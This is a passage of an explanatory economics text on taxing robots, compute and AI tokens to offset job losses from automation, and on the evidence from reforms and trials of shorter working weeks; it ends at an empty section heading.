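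Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2017), in *Should Robots be Taxed?*, explain that the theorem assumes a government has enough separate taxes to change every relative price in the economy. In their model, the government would have to tax two people with the same income differently if they did different kinds of work. Real income taxes mostly don't do that. A full-time claims assessor and a part-time surgeon who each earn $40,000 face much the same tax schedule, although software may threaten only one of their jobs.

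### How a small tax can help

Suppose a claims assessor earns $20 an hour and an engineer earns $50. The assessor works 40 hours, for $800 a week. The government wants to help assessors but can observe only incomes, so it pays a top-up to anyone who earns $800. An engineer can earn $800 in 16 hours, collect the top-up and take the rest of the week off. The larger the top-up, the more engineers will do this, which limits how much the government can give.

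A tax on robots changes what assessors and engineers are paid before any top-up. If robots replace assessors and make engineers more productive, using fewer robots might raise the assessor's pay to $21 an hour and lower the engineer's to $49. The assessor then earns $840 for 40 hours, and an engineer has to work 17.1 hours to match that. Engineers have slightly less reason to cut their hours to claim the top-up, so the government can afford a slightly larger one. The best robot tax balances this benefit against the output lost by using too few robots.

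The argument for taxing robots works only if robots change relative pay. In 1976 Anthony Atkinson and Joseph Stiglitz showed that if one kind of worker can replace another, a tax on production goods does not narrow the pay gap between them. Hisahiro Naito showed in 1999 that this result can fail when the two kinds of worker do different work.

### How large the tax should be

Guerreiro and his co-authors calculate the best tax on robots for an economy resembling the United States, in which robots keep getting cheaper. In their model, people choose between routine and non-routine work before starting their careers and cannot switch later. The best tax is 7% in the first decade, 3% in the second, 1% in the third and zero after that.

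The tax disappears because the workers it protects retire. Workers already in routine jobs when automation accelerates can't retrain, so helping them doesn't discourage retraining. Young people can still choose their occupation, and generous help for future routine workers would encourage too many of them to enter jobs that robots are taking over.

A government might find it hard to keep to this plan. In 30 years there will be another group of mid-career routine workers who can no longer retrain, and taxing robots again would help them too. If young people expect the tax to return, fewer will choose non-routine work. The plan also assumes that people starting out know which occupations are safe from automation. That was easier when machines mostly took over routine work. If AI keeps automating work in new occupations, every decade may have workers who chose an occupation sensibly but still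 lost out, and the case for a tax could last longer than the model implies.

Guerreiro and colleagues reject Gates's original reason for the tax, which was to replace the income tax that displaced workers no longer pay. In their model, automation raises total output and tax revenue, so there is no lost revenue to replace. Bastani and colleagues also expect revenue to rise, but more slowly than demand for public services.

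Other models of this kind also produce small taxes. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning make fewer assumptions about how the economy works and rely more on estimates of how robots have changed wages at different levels of pay. They find that the best tax on robots is between 1% and 3.7%. Under some conditions, it can fall as automation advances, even if inequality rises, because the tax does more damage when the economy depends more heavily on robots. Uwe Thuemmel's *Optimal Taxation of Robots*, which distinguishes routine work from manual and cognitive non-routine work, also supports a positive tax, but the gain is small and becomes negligible as robots get cheaper.

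This argument for a robot tax would no longer apply under full automation, because the tax could not support routine workers' wages if no employer wanted to hire them at any wage.

Nakatani and Miyamoto (2026), in *Optimal Taxation in the Automation Era*, find that the best robot tax is zero. They use an elasticity of substitution of 1.9 between unskilled workers and automation, and say the answer could change if AI became a much closer substitute for workers. The result depends at least as much on two other assumptions. The first is that the government can send money directly to unskilled workers, whereas the case for a robot tax assumes it cannot. The second is that only the economy's long-run positions before and after automation matter. Guerreiro and his colleagues would tax robots only during the transition, so the two papers agree that the long-run tax should be zero.

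Their measure of welfare also gives no special weight to the poor. A 2% rise in an owner's consumption counts as much as a 2% rise in an unskilled worker's. The ranking of the other taxes is less secure than the result for robots. Nakatani and Miyamoto recommended cutting the consumption tax in an April draft, but recommend raising it in the July version.

AI may reverse the argument for taxing automation, because it can replace well-paid office workers. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, assume that ordinary machinery raises the pay of cognitive workers relative to manual workers and that AI lowers it. In their model, as long as the government is redistributing from cognitive to manual workers, AI helps by narrowing the pay gap, so the best policy is to subsidise AI and tax other machinery. Once AI has lowered cognitive workers'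 pay far enough, the best policy is to tax AI and subsidise other machinery.

The paper describes the turning point as the moment when cognitive workers start to consider manual jobs. But in its equations, the turning point comes when manual workers might work less to claim help meant for cognitive workers, which would normally mean that manual work had become better paid. That is further off than a few programmers training as electricians. The paper gives no tax rate and assumes that workers can never change from one type to the other. If young people could, the tax might again be temporary.

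| Model | Assumption that matters most | Best tax on automation |
|---|---|---|
| Guerreiro and colleagues | Workers already in routine jobs cannot retrain | 7%, 3% and 1% over three decades, then zero |
| Costinot and Werning | Robots have widened wage gaps only moderately | 1% to 3.7% |
| Thuemmel | Robots replace routine workers and assist the rest | Small, and close to zero as robots get cheaper |
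| Nakatani and Miyamoto | Government can pay unskilled workers directly, and only the long run counts | Zero |
| Growiec and colleagues | AI lowers the relative pay of cognitive workers | A subsidy at first, a tax later |

*Automation and Optimal Taxation* (Kleven and Zidar, 2026) also divides production into tasks, and finds that automation calls for more progressive taxes on labour. Such taxes can narrow the income gap between workers without making machines more expensive, but they don't tax profits.

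None of these taxes would stop much automation. A 7% tax raises the cost of an $80 machine to $85.60, still well below the $100 cost of a worker. It would deter only so-so automation, where the machine costs more than about $93.50 before tax. A much larger tax needs a different justification, such as the gap between taxes on labour and on equipment, or the sales that firms lose when other firms cut jobs. In the earlier example with seven firms, the corrective tax that Falk and Tsoukalas propose would double the price of AI.

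### Robots, computing power or layoffs

The models include a tax on "robots" but don't define the term. The usual industrial definition covers programmable machines that move in at least three directions, such as welding arms, but not ticket machines or software that approves loans. A tax based on this definition would therefore miss most of what AI does in offices, and would give manufacturers a reason to design machines that fall just outside the definition.

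Computing power is easier to measure, but the same chips that run a customer-service agent are also used to forecast the weather and search for new drugs. A compute tax is therefore closer to a general tax on capital than to a tax on replacing workers. To see how such a tax affects wages in the task model, suppose AI has raised the share of automated tasks from 40% to 45%, as in the earlier example, and the government then puts a 10% tax on all machines and gives the revenue to workers.

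| | Wage | Revenue | Total for workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 1.160 | 0 | 1.160 |
| Capital stock fixed, no tax | 1.078 | 0 | 1.078 |
| Capital stock fixed, 10% tax | 1.078 | 0.080 | 1.158 |
| Capital freely supplied, no tax | 1.200 | 0 | 1.200 |
| Capital freely supplied, 10% tax | 1.110 | 0.083 | 1.193 |

If the capital stock is fixed, owners bear the whole tax, and the revenue can replace nearly all of what workers have lost. If capital is freely supplied, wages fall by slightly more than the revenue can replace, which is Albrecht's objection to capital taxes in general. A permanent compute tax could therefore hurt workers, but a temporary one could help them before new capital arrives. That period might be brief, since AI chips lose value quickly and investors could soon respond to the tax by not replacing them.

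Some politicians would instead tax the electricity that data centres use. Andrea Salinas, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, has proposed one cent per kilowatt-hour for centres with a capacity above one megawatt. Leddy, in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*, reports Salinas's estimate that this would raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies that 176 billion kilowatt-hours would be taxed. An electricity tax makes sense as a way to cover the costs that data centres impose on the grid. It is a poor response to job losses, because a more efficient chip can replace more workers while using less power. Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, argue more generally that each AI tax has to match the harm it is meant to reduce.

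A tax on layoffs would target the harm more directly. American states already do something similar, since employers who lay off more workers generally pay higher contributions for unemployment insurance. But to tax only the layoffs caused by AI, a tax office would have to decide whether AI, weak sales or a bad manager was behind each one. If it taxed all layoffs equally, firms would be more reluctant to hire. The tax would also miss firms that hire fewer beginners instead of laying workers off.

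### How a token tax treats two tools

One advantage of taxing tokens is that AI companies already count them. Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman from Texas, notes in The American Prospect that the companies track usage to bill their largest customers. The count measures how much text or data a model has processed, but doesn't show what happened to workers.

Suppose tokens cost $3 per million. A programmer who uses an AI system to read and rewrite large amounts of code uses 2 billion tokens a year, which cost $6,000. She keeps her job and produces more. A firm replaces a customer-service agent who earned $40,000 with a chatbot that answers 10,000 enquiries a year. At 20,000 tokens per enquiry, it uses 200 million tokens, which cost $600.

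| | Tool that assists a programmer | Tool that replaces an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens a year | 2 billion | 200 million |
| Cost of tokens | $6,000 | $600 |
| Token tax at 10% | $600 | $60 |
| Payroll tax no longer paid | none | $6,120 |

The token tax on the tool that assists a worker is ten times the tax on the tool that replaces one. To replace the lost payroll tax, the token tax rate would have to be 1,020%, and at that rate the tax on the tool that assists the programmer would be $61,200 a year.

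Conversely, software that replaces a programmer may use far more tokens than a program that takes notes for a nurse. Reason Foundation's *A 'compute tax' is the wrong answer* points out that writing text takes fewer tokens than coding or making images and video. A token tax therefore depends on how much computing a task needs, which has no fixed relation to how many people lose work.

Supporters could reply that the aim of the tax matters less than the revenue, which the government can spend on displaced workers whatever its source. That is a fair defence of a token tax as a source of money, but taxes on profits or consumption raise money from a much broader base. It also matters who pays. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens that households buy before the tokens that businesses use. Tom Steyer proposed roughly the reverse in his campaign for governor of California. According to Bloomberg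 Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, his tax would have applied to "large-scale corporate AI use — not consumers".

Taxing businesses on their sales can also mean taxing the same AI twice. Suppose a developer sells $100 of AI to a software firm, which builds it into a product and sells that to an insurer for $300. If the developer and the software firm each owe 3% of their sales, the government collects $12. If one company does both steps, it owes only $9, so the tax rewards mergers in an industry already concentrated in a few large firms. A value-added tax avoids this because businesses can reclaim the tax they pay on their purchases.

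### Falling prices and avoidance

Token prices fall so quickly that a fixed charge per token would soon be far too high. For AI at the level of GPT-3.5, a charge of $1 per million tokens would have been a 5% tax in November 2022 and a tax of more than 1,400% by October 2024. A tax set at 5% of the price avoids this, but the revenue per token falls with the price. Over those two years, people would have had to use 286 times as many tokens to keep revenue steady.

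The AI Daily Brief, a newsletter, estimates that prices fall 200-fold a year. The GPT-3.5 figures imply about 19-fold, though prices for other abilities have fallen at different rates. At either rate, a fixed charge is unworkable because legislators would have to keep revising it. A tax set as a percentage of revenue is much safer, because customers have used the savings to buy more tokens and better models.

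Developers could also change what a token is. If a company made its tokens twice as long, a page of text would contain half as many, and a tax on the number of tokens would fall by half for the same service. In an interview in TaxProf Blog, Casar said this is why his bill would tax the value of the tokens or the revenue from selling AI, whichever is higher.

Customers can avoid a tax on American providers by using foreign ones, since a request can travel to a data centre in another country in a fraction of a second. Taxing sales based on the customer's location solves this when the customer is buying something recognisable as AI. But an American insurer could hire an Irish firm that uses AI to process claims. The insurer would then be importing claims processing, and its bill would list no AI tokens to tax.

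A company can also download an open-weight model and run it on its own computers without buying tokens from anyone. A tax could still cover this use, but only if the company measured and reported it. The tax office would then have to check every user, instead of the few large sellers it can check for ordinary AI services.

### South Korea and the European Parliament

In 2017, South Korea's government announced a smaller tax credit for companies that invested in automation, and commentators often describe the country as the first to tax robots. Companies could previously subtract between 3% and 7% of the cost from their tax bill, depending on their size, and the government proposed to cut the credit by up to two percentage points. For a large company, a fall from 3% to 1% would raise the net cost of a $1 million machine from $970,000 to $990,000, or by about 2%. That increase is within the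 range of the small taxes in the models, although it comes from a reduced subsidy rather than a new tax.

The change is a useful example of how to implement such a policy, because the tax office already had a list of equipment that qualified for the credit and didn't have to define a robot or collect a new tax. The change provides little evidence about jobs, because the effect of a 2% difference in price is too small to separate from other influences on Korean factories at the time.

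The European Parliament considered a more ambitious idea. A draft report by Mady Delvaux, a member from Luxembourg, raised the possibility of requiring companies to disclose how much robots contributed to their results, so that governments could use the figures for tax and social security. In February 2017 the Parliament approved a resolution on rules for robots but rejected the idea of a robot tax. Even a vote in favor would not have created a tax, because the resolution was not binding and EU tax laws generally need the agreement of every member government.

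### The American token-tax bill

Casar introduced the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (2026) on August 6 with two other Democrats, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Congress's record shows that the bill went to two House committees. A fourth Democrat, Ro Khanna, joined later that month, according to PolicyRisk, which tracks legislation.

The bill would tax large AI companies on either the value of their tokens or their AI revenue, whichever produces the higher tax. According to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026), the rates would start at 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue when unemployment is 5% or less, and rise with unemployment. The token tax would therefore be the higher one only when the tokens were worth more than one and a half times what the company charged for them. That could happen with subscriptions. If a customer pays $200 a month and uses tokens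 that would cost $1,000 at list prices, and the tax office values them at those prices, the company owes $20 instead of $6.

The money would pay for a new Work Protection Administration, which would fund jobs in housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care. At the starting rate, every $100 billion of AI sales would bring in $3 billion, enough for 50,000 jobs at $60,000 each, or about 0.03% of the American workforce. At first the scheme would be tiny compared with the mass unemployment its sponsors fear. Its usefulness depends on how steeply the rate rises and how fast AI sales grow.

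In Greg Casar's announcement, *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), Brown University computer scientist Serena Booth defends starting the tax at a low rate. She argues that the tax will raise little if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs, and that if AI does, the country will already have a way to pay for new ones. Linking the rate to unemployment makes the tax a kind of insurance, which suits a risk that nobody can forecast well.

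The trigger is still crude. According to PolicyRisk, it uses U-4, which counts unemployed people and those who have given up looking because they think there is no work for them. It does not count a former translator who now earns half as much in a shop, or a graduate who stays at university because no one is hiring. A recession would also raise the tax, even if AI had nothing to do with it. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study AI's effects, including lower pay and shorter hours, and the results could eventually support a better trigger.

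For most AI, the bill would not distinguish between assisting workers and replacing them. The exception is open-weight models, where the company using the model would pay the tax if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. Suppose a hospital uses such a model to write up doctors' notes and, a year later, does not replace a typist who retires. Whether it owes the tax would depend on why it installed the model, which it could easily misreport. The rule would also give companies a reason to prefer open-weight models and to describe them all as assistants.

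Casar's announcement also presents the tax as a way to help cancel out the tax break for automation, but its starting rates would close little of the gap between taxes on labour and taxes on equipment.

### Other proposals and the alternative of neutral taxes

Interest in taxing AI extends beyond the left. President Trump wants AI companies to give "something back to the public", and the Republican senator Josh Hawley has said he is open to a tax, Michel reports. But the main bills and detailed plans come from Democrats and from Bernie Sanders, an independent. The bills will lapse if this Congress doesn't pass them before it ends in early January 2027.

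| Sponsor | What the proposal would do | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Tax AI companies on tokens or revenue, at 2% or 3% to start | House bill, August 2026 |
| Salinas | Tax data centres' electricity at one cent per kilowatt-hour | House bill, August 2026 |
| Mark Warner | End immediate deductions for data centres | Senate bill, July 2026 |
| Ron Wyden | End several tax breaks for data centres and tax their operators' receipts | White paper, August 2026 |
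| Sanders | Take a one-time 50% tax from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares | Senate bill, June 2026 |

Some conservatives want to prevent such taxes. In July 2025 the American Legislative Exchange Council, which writes model laws for conservative state legislators, adopted one that would stop states from singling out AI for higher taxes, according to the Taxpayers Protection Alliance's *Taxing Bias* (2025).

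Critics warn that the federal proposals would send investment abroad. Leddy reports that Andrew Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson of the Tax Foundation object to the Warner and Wyden plans because neither covers data centres in other countries. They would rather tax the profits from AI. Scott Lincicome of the Cato Institute also warns that data centres will go overseas if America blocks them, but he expects companies to build them in the United States even without the subsidies they now receive. If he is right about the subsidies, a small tax would probably not drive many data centres away either.

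A tax on profits would raise money without slowing automation. Whether that matters depends on the aim of the tax. In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel complain that politicians are choosing between taxes before saying what a tax is for. They expect a tax specifically on AI to slow adoption without raising much money, and favour broader changes to how America taxes capital.

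Michel also opposes new AI taxes, but he would end subsidies for AI, including energy credits for projects that power data centres and property-tax cuts in some states. He would tax AI fortunes when their owners spend them. *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026), written for the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a more left-leaning think tank, proposes taxing large capital gains as they build up or when heirs receive them. It also proposes changing depreciation rules so that the tax system treats automation and labour about equally.

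The two sides agree that taxes should be neutral, but Michel thinks the present deductions already are, while Wamhoff and his co-authors think they favour machines. The amount at stake is modest for any one purchase. If a company had to deduct a $1,000 server in equal parts over five years, starting at once, the deductions would be worth about $191 at a 5% interest rate, compared with $210 under the present rule. The server's cost after tax would rise 2.4%, from $790 to $809. This increase is about as large as the change South Korea announced, and within the range that Costinot and Werning recommend for robots. Slower deductions would not require defining a token or finding out why a worker left. But a rule for data centres alone would still tax AI that assists workers as heavily as AI that replaces them.

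## Would a shorter working week share the gains?

Taxes, cash payments and public funds would share the gains from AI as money, while a shorter working week would share them as time. If AI lets people do five days' work in four, they could have Fridays off and still earn the same.

People campaign for shorter hours for two reasons, which need different evidence. Some want workers to take some of the gains from higher productivity as free time. Others want to spread the available work over more people, which economists call work-sharing. Evidence that staff are happier on a four-day week is a good argument for free time, but it doesn't show that anyone unemployed got a job. Many campaigns, including the one for Britain's Factory Acts, were about health and quality of life. Work-sharing tends to become popular when unemployment is high, as Hunt (1998), in *Hours Reductions as Work-Sharing*,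 observes of the 1930s and of Europe after 1975.

### Taking the gains as free time

In 1930 Keynes predicted that within a century people in rich countries would be four to eight times better off and might work 15 hours a week. He was roughly right about incomes. But Americans still work an average of 34 hours a week, down from 38 in 1950, according to *AI will not give you Fridays off* (Schawbel, 2026). Output per hour has grown by an average of 2.1% a year since 1950, a nearly fivefold rise, so an American can now produce in about eight hours what took a full week then. Nearly all of that gain went into producing more.

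Workers in other countries took more of the gains as free time. Hunt finds that American workers worked as many hours a year in 1996 as in 1960, while hours fell by at least 10% in almost every other rich country she compared. Part-time work explains some of the difference, and stronger unions probably explain some of the rest.

Americans may also have wanted the money more. In a 1989 survey that Hunt cites, 33% of American workers wanted to work more for more pay, and only 6% wanted to work less for less pay. Among Germans, the figures were 13.5% and 10.1%. A shorter week is much more popular when pay doesn't fall. When Schawbel's own 2018 research asked how many days people would work if their pay stayed the same, the most popular answer was four.

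If the gains from AI go mostly to capital, workers' raises will be too small to let them cut their hours much. In the task model with freely supplied capital, AI raised output by 13% and the wage by 3%. A worker who took her whole raise as time off could cut her week from 40 hours to 38.7. If her pay had grown as fast as output, she could have cut it to about 35.5. A law that requires the same pay for fewer hours is an attempt to make employers pay for the difference.

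### The cost of the same pay for fewer hours

Suppose a claims assessor earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and settles 80 claims. Her time costs $25 an hour, or $12.50 a claim. If she works 32 hours for the same pay, the hourly cost rises 25% to $31.25. At her old pace she would settle only 64 claims, at $15.63 each. To bring the cost back to $12.50 a claim, she would have to settle 80 claims in 32 hours, which is 25% more per hour.

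The same calculation works for any cut in hours:

required rise in output per hour = old hours / new hours − 1

| Change in the working week | Required rise in output per hour | Years of growth at 2.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 40 to 39 hours | 2.6% | 1.2 |
| 44 to 40 hours | 10% | 4.6 |
| 39 to 35 hours | 11.4% | 5.2 |
| 40 to 32 hours | 25% | 10.7 |

Ordinary productivity growth would therefore offset the cost of a 32-hour week in about eleven years, provided weekly pay, adjusted for the prices firms charge, did not rise in the meantime.

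It is hard for a shorter working week to both preserve pay and create jobs. Suppose an insurance assessor who settles 80 claims in 40 hours moves to 32 hours on the same pay. If she still settles 80, the insurer can afford her shorter week but has no reason to hire anyone. If she settles 64, 16 claims are left for someone else, but each claim costs 25% more in wages.

### The lump-of-labour objection

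Work-sharing divides the same hours of work among more people. A firm that needs 4,000 hours a week, for example, can employ 125 people for 32 hours instead of 100 people for 40. Economists object that this assumes the amount of work is fixed, which they call the lump-of-labour fallacy. When an hour of labour becomes more expensive, a firm may raise its prices and sell less, or buy machines to do some of the work.

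An hour of labour can cost a firm more even if weekly pay falls in line with hours. Suppose an employee earns $1,000 for a 40-hour week and costs the firm another $200 a week in health insurance and training. The total is $1,200, or $30 an hour. If the firm cuts both hours and pay by a fifth, the total is $1,000, or $31.25 an hour. The firm may prefer paying its existing staff overtime to hiring, because overtime doesn't add another person's insurance.

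But the objection can go too far. Even if the amount of work isn't fixed, shorter hours can still raise employment in some circumstances:

- In a recession, firms may have too few orders to keep everyone busy. Many European governments then pay part of the wages of staff on reduced hours. Giulia Giupponi and Camille Landais found that Italy's scheme saved many jobs after the 2008 financial crisis, but that the effect faded once firms stopped receiving the money.
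- A factory with shorter shifts may be able to fit in an extra one. Two six-hour shifts keep a machine running for twelve hours a day instead of eight.
- Employers with enough power over their workers may demand longer hours, for less pay, than they could in a competitive market. Batut, Garnero and Tondini (2022), in *The Employment Effects of Working Time Reductions*, note that a cut in hours with no loss of pay could then raise employment, at least until employers held back later pay rises.

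Theory therefore doesn't settle the question, but several countries have tried the policy.

### Germany's industry agreements

After a long strike in 1984, the German metalworkers' union IG Metall won a cut in its industry's standard week from 40 hours to 38.5. By 1995 the standard was 35. Other industries shortened their weeks by different amounts and at different times, so Hunt could compare them.

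For each hour that German industries took off their standard week, people worked almost an hour less. Their hourly pay rose by 2% to 2.4% relative to industries that made no cut. A rise of 2.5% would have fully made up for the lost hour, so workers gave up little weekly pay. The unions had also promised more jobs, but in *Has Work-Sharing Worked in Germany?* (1999) Hunt concludes that the policy may have reduced employment, though her estimates are too imprecise to show by how much.

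The cuts may have given families more free time than the agreements required. When a man worked an hour less because of the new standard, his employed wife or partner worked about 13 minutes less, perhaps because couples wanted time off together.

### France in 1982 and 2000

In February 1982 François Mitterrand's government cut the French working week from 40 hours to 39, and about 90% of workers kept the same monthly pay. Crépon and Kramarz (2000), in *Employed 40 Hours or Not-Employed 39*, compared people who worked 40 hours in March 1981 with similar people who already worked 36 to 39. They estimate that 2% to 4% of the affected workers lost their jobs because of the change.

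Minimum-wage workers fared worst. Firms had to keep paying existing minimum-wage staff for 40 hours but could pay new recruits for 39, so they saved about 100 francs a month by replacing someone. Because some of the workers who lost their jobs were replaced, Crépon and Kramarz think that extra job losses of around 8% among low-paid workers meant a fall in employment of about 2%. The government had also raised the minimum wage by 5% the previous July, which makes the effect of the shorter week harder to isolate.

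France went much further with a 1998 law that cut the week from 39 hours to 35 at the same pay. Firms with at least 20 workers had to comply by 2000 and smaller ones by 2002. Firms that shortened their hours could claim payroll tax cuts, which were largest for low-paid workers.

Carry, Montialoux and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of a Shorter Workweek on Employment, Output, and Productivity*, compared firms with 22 to 48 employees with firms with 10 to 18, which had two more years to prepare for a shorter workweek. Total working hours at the larger firms fell by 6% relative to the smaller firms. The larger firms' output fell by 1%, and their number of jobs did not change.

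Firms differed in how many full-time staff they had and in how much tax relief they could claim, so Carry and colleagues could estimate the effects of the shorter week and the tax cuts separately. They calculate that the shorter week would have reduced employment by 4% and output by 1.6% without the tax cuts. Each job that the tax cuts saved cost the government 63% of a year's wage, before counting any taxes the worker paid.

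Output per hour rose by about 5%, but only part of this could be because rested people work better. Some of the increase came from employing fewer low-skilled workers, and some from having more equipment for each hour of work. After allowing for both, Carry and colleagues estimate that productivity rose by 2%.

The reform did little to move income from owners to workers. Lower profits accounted for 30% of the fall in output, and lower pay for lower-skilled workers accounted for the other 70%. The same team's *The Unequal Effects of Shorter Workweeks* (2026) reports that lower-skilled workers lost both jobs and earnings, while firms hired enough extra higher-skilled staff to make up for that group's shorter hours. People who kept their jobs gained free time, which output figures don't value, but much of that gain came at the expense of the least skilled.

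Some studies of the 35-hour week are less negative. Earlier research credited it with 300,000 to 400,000 new jobs, although the tax cuts may explain much of that. *The 35 hour workweek in France*, which also compares large firms with small ones, finds no effect on total employment but more turnover, as firms let go of workers who had become more expensive. It also finds signs that women benefited from the shorter week. Askenazy points out in *Working time regulation in France from 1996 to 2012* that the policy also restructured much of French labour law, and that later governments gradually dismantled it.

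### The Alsace-Moselle comparison

In 2009 Matthieu Chemin and Étienne Wasmer studied the 35-hour week by comparing Alsace-Moselle with the rest of France. Alsace-Moselle, which belonged to Germany from 1871 to 1918, has two more public holidays. Until a court stopped them in October 2002, firms there could count those days towards the required cut in hours, so they only had to reduce the week to 35 hours and 21 minutes. If shorter hours created jobs, Alsace-Moselle should have gained fewer than the rest of France. Chemin and Wasmer found no significant difference, and opponents of the 35-hour week have cited this as proof that the policy failed.

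Godechot (2016), in *L'Alsace-Moselle peut-elle décider des 35 heures ?*, found a mistake in Chemin and Wasmer's code. The code counted firms of unknown size as having more than 20 employees, so in four of the years every worker appeared to work for a large firm. After correcting this and allowing for the region's position on the German border, Godechot found that hours had fallen as much in Alsace-Moselle as elsewhere. If this is right, the comparison cannot show how shorter hours affect employment. Godechot published these results as a preliminary comment, and Chemin and Wasmer have replied to them.

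Even without the error, the comparison would be weak evidence, because a 21-minute difference is less than a tenth of the four-hour cut. Chemin and Wasmer themselves said their results were compatible with 155,000 new jobs.

### Portugal, and five European reforms together

In December 1996 Portugal began to cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 without reducing monthly pay. Studies of the effect on jobs seem to disagree. *How Working Time Reduction Affects Employment and Earnings* (2008) finds that workers whose hours fell were no more likely to lose their jobs. *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* (Asai, Lopes and Tondini, 2024) finds that employment and output fell at affected firms.

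Both findings can be true, because firms adjusted by hiring less. A study that follows people already employed misses those whom firms never hired. The estimates also depend on the method. A 2022 version of *Firm-Level Effects of Reductions in Working Hours* found only a small and statistically insignificant fall in employment, and reported that firms kept up their sales partly by raising prices. Another study, which compared local labour markets, found that employment rose.

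Batut and colleagues studied Portugal together with France, Belgium, Italy and Slovenia, which all cut their standard weeks between 1997 and 2003. Within each country, they compared industries where many people worked longer than the new limit with industries where few did. Hours per worker fell by 1.3% more in the first group. If firms had shared out all of that work, employment there would have risen by 1.3%. Instead it fell slightly. The fall could be due to chance, but the data rule out full work-sharing. This method would miss any effect spread evenly across a country, such as extra hiring in every industry.

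| Cut in hours | Hourly pay | Employment | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1985–1994 (Hunt) | Rose almost enough to keep weekly pay level | May have fallen | Not estimated |
| France, 1982 (Crépon and Kramarz) | Rose enough to keep most monthly pay level | 2% to 4% of affected workers lost jobs | Not estimated |
| France, 2000, with tax cuts (Carry and colleagues) | Up 4% for full-time staff | No change | −1% |
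| France, 2000, without tax cuts (Carry and colleagues) | Not estimated separately | −4% | −1.6% |
| Portugal, 1996 (Asai and colleagues) | Rose, since monthly pay did not fall | Fell | Fell |
| Five countries (Batut and colleagues) | +1.8%, not significant | −2.3%, not significant | −2.5%, not significant |

Most of these reforms left weekly or monthly pay unchanged, so they were a poor test of work-sharing with lower pay. Quebec was a better test, because weekly pay fell with hours when it cut its standard week from 44 hours to 40 in the late 1990s. Mikal Skuterud still found no gain in employment. On this evidence, shorter hours are an unreliable way to create jobs, though job losses have usually been modest.

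### Trials of the four-day week

The evidence on free time is much more encouraging. In the largest published study (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025), Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues followed 2,896 employees at 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations spent some weeks reorganising their work, for example by cutting unnecessary meetings, and then tried a four-day week for six months with no loss of pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better mental and physical health. Staff at 12 companies that did not change their hours reported no such improvement. The people whose own hours fell most tended to gain most, and better sleep and less fatigue accounted for part of the benefit.

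Employers have also been pleased. Schawbel describes a trial by the campaign group 4 Day Week Global with more than 900 workers at 33 businesses, none of which planned to go back to five days. At the firms that provided figures, revenue rose by 8% during the trial and was 38% higher than a year earlier. Shorter hours are unlikely to have caused a 38% rise. The firms may already have been growing quickly, and many businesses were still recovering from the pandemic in 2022.

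These trials are reasonable evidence that a four-day week can work well for firms that choose it, but much weaker evidence about a law that would apply to everyone. Suppose 20 firms in every 100 could fit their work into four days. Those 20 are the most likely to volunteer, and nearly all of them will keep the new schedule. A law would also cover the other 80. A software company can cancel meetings, but a care home that needs someone on duty all night cannot fit 40 hours of supervision into 32. In a column for CEPR, a network of economists, Batut and colleagues warn that trials companies opt into may not identify the effects of a shorter week.

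Six months is also too short to observe how employers would pay for a permanent change. They might give smaller raises for several years, hire fewer people or buy more software. Employees might keep up a faster pace for a few months but not for a decade. Most of the measures are answers to questionnaires, and people who hope to keep their Fridays off have a reason to say the trial is going well, even if most answer honestly.

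The preparation for a trial also makes its results harder to interpret. Microsoft Japan reported a 40% rise in productivity when it tried a four-day week in 2019, but it also limited meetings to 30 minutes and five people. Much of the gain might have come from the meeting limits alone.

A better test would assign the shorter week at random among firms willing to try it, and follow their hiring and pay for years. Even that would not show what would happen at unwilling firms. Seminal's *Could a four-day week work for everyone?* describes a new European project, Four4ALL, which has data on about 390 firms and 12,000 workers from earlier pilots. The project plans to examine both long-term adopters and failed experiments, which should help correct the bias towards successful firms.

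### The 32-hour bill

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Mark Takano reintroduced the Thirty-Two Hour Workweek Act. It would lower the US overtime threshold from 40 hours a week to 32 over about four years, according to *Bernie Sanders says if AI is coming for workers* (Sataua, 2026). Employers could not cut workers' weekly pay or benefits because of the change. They would also owe overtime after eight hours in a day, and double pay after twelve.

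The bill's timetable is demanding. For a 32-hour week to leave unit labour costs unchanged after four years, output per hour would have to grow by 5.7% a year. At the usual 2.1%, it would grow by less than 9% in that time, and unit labour costs would rise by about 15% even if weekly pay did not rise. France used payroll tax cuts to limit such increases, but the bill includes no similar help for employers.

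Employers could still ask for 40 hours, at a cost that would depend on how courts interpreted the ban on pay cuts. If the assessor's $1,000 became her pay for 32 hours, the other eight hours would cost $46.88 each at time and a half, and her week would cost $1,375. If her basic rate stayed at $25 an hour, a 40-hour week would cost $1,100, only $100 more than a 32-hour week. Most employers would then keep her for the full 40 hours, and she would get a raise instead of a day off.

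The bill covers only employees who are entitled to overtime. American law exempts many managers, professionals and well-paid computer workers from overtime rules, so the bill would miss many of the office jobs most exposed to AI.

Sataua also reports an estimate by Schor, who helped lead the four-day-week research, that productivity gains from AI could let 35 million Americans, 28% of the workforce, move to a 32-hour week within a decade. That would require much larger savings than researchers have measured so far. The Danish workers who used chatbots in 2024 saved about 3% of their time, which is 72 minutes in a 40-hour week. Newer systems can do far more, but employers would also have to shorten hours. Schawbel doubts they will, because firms have usually used new technology to produce more.

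In its April 2026 paper, OpenAI more cautiously suggests pilots of a four-day week without a pay cut, as Angelo (2026) reports in *Sam Altman's big pitch to fix the big AI mess*. Pilots would let firms find out whether they can maintain output before committing, but a voluntary scheme would do little for workers whose employers declined to join.

### Can growth pay for fewer hours?

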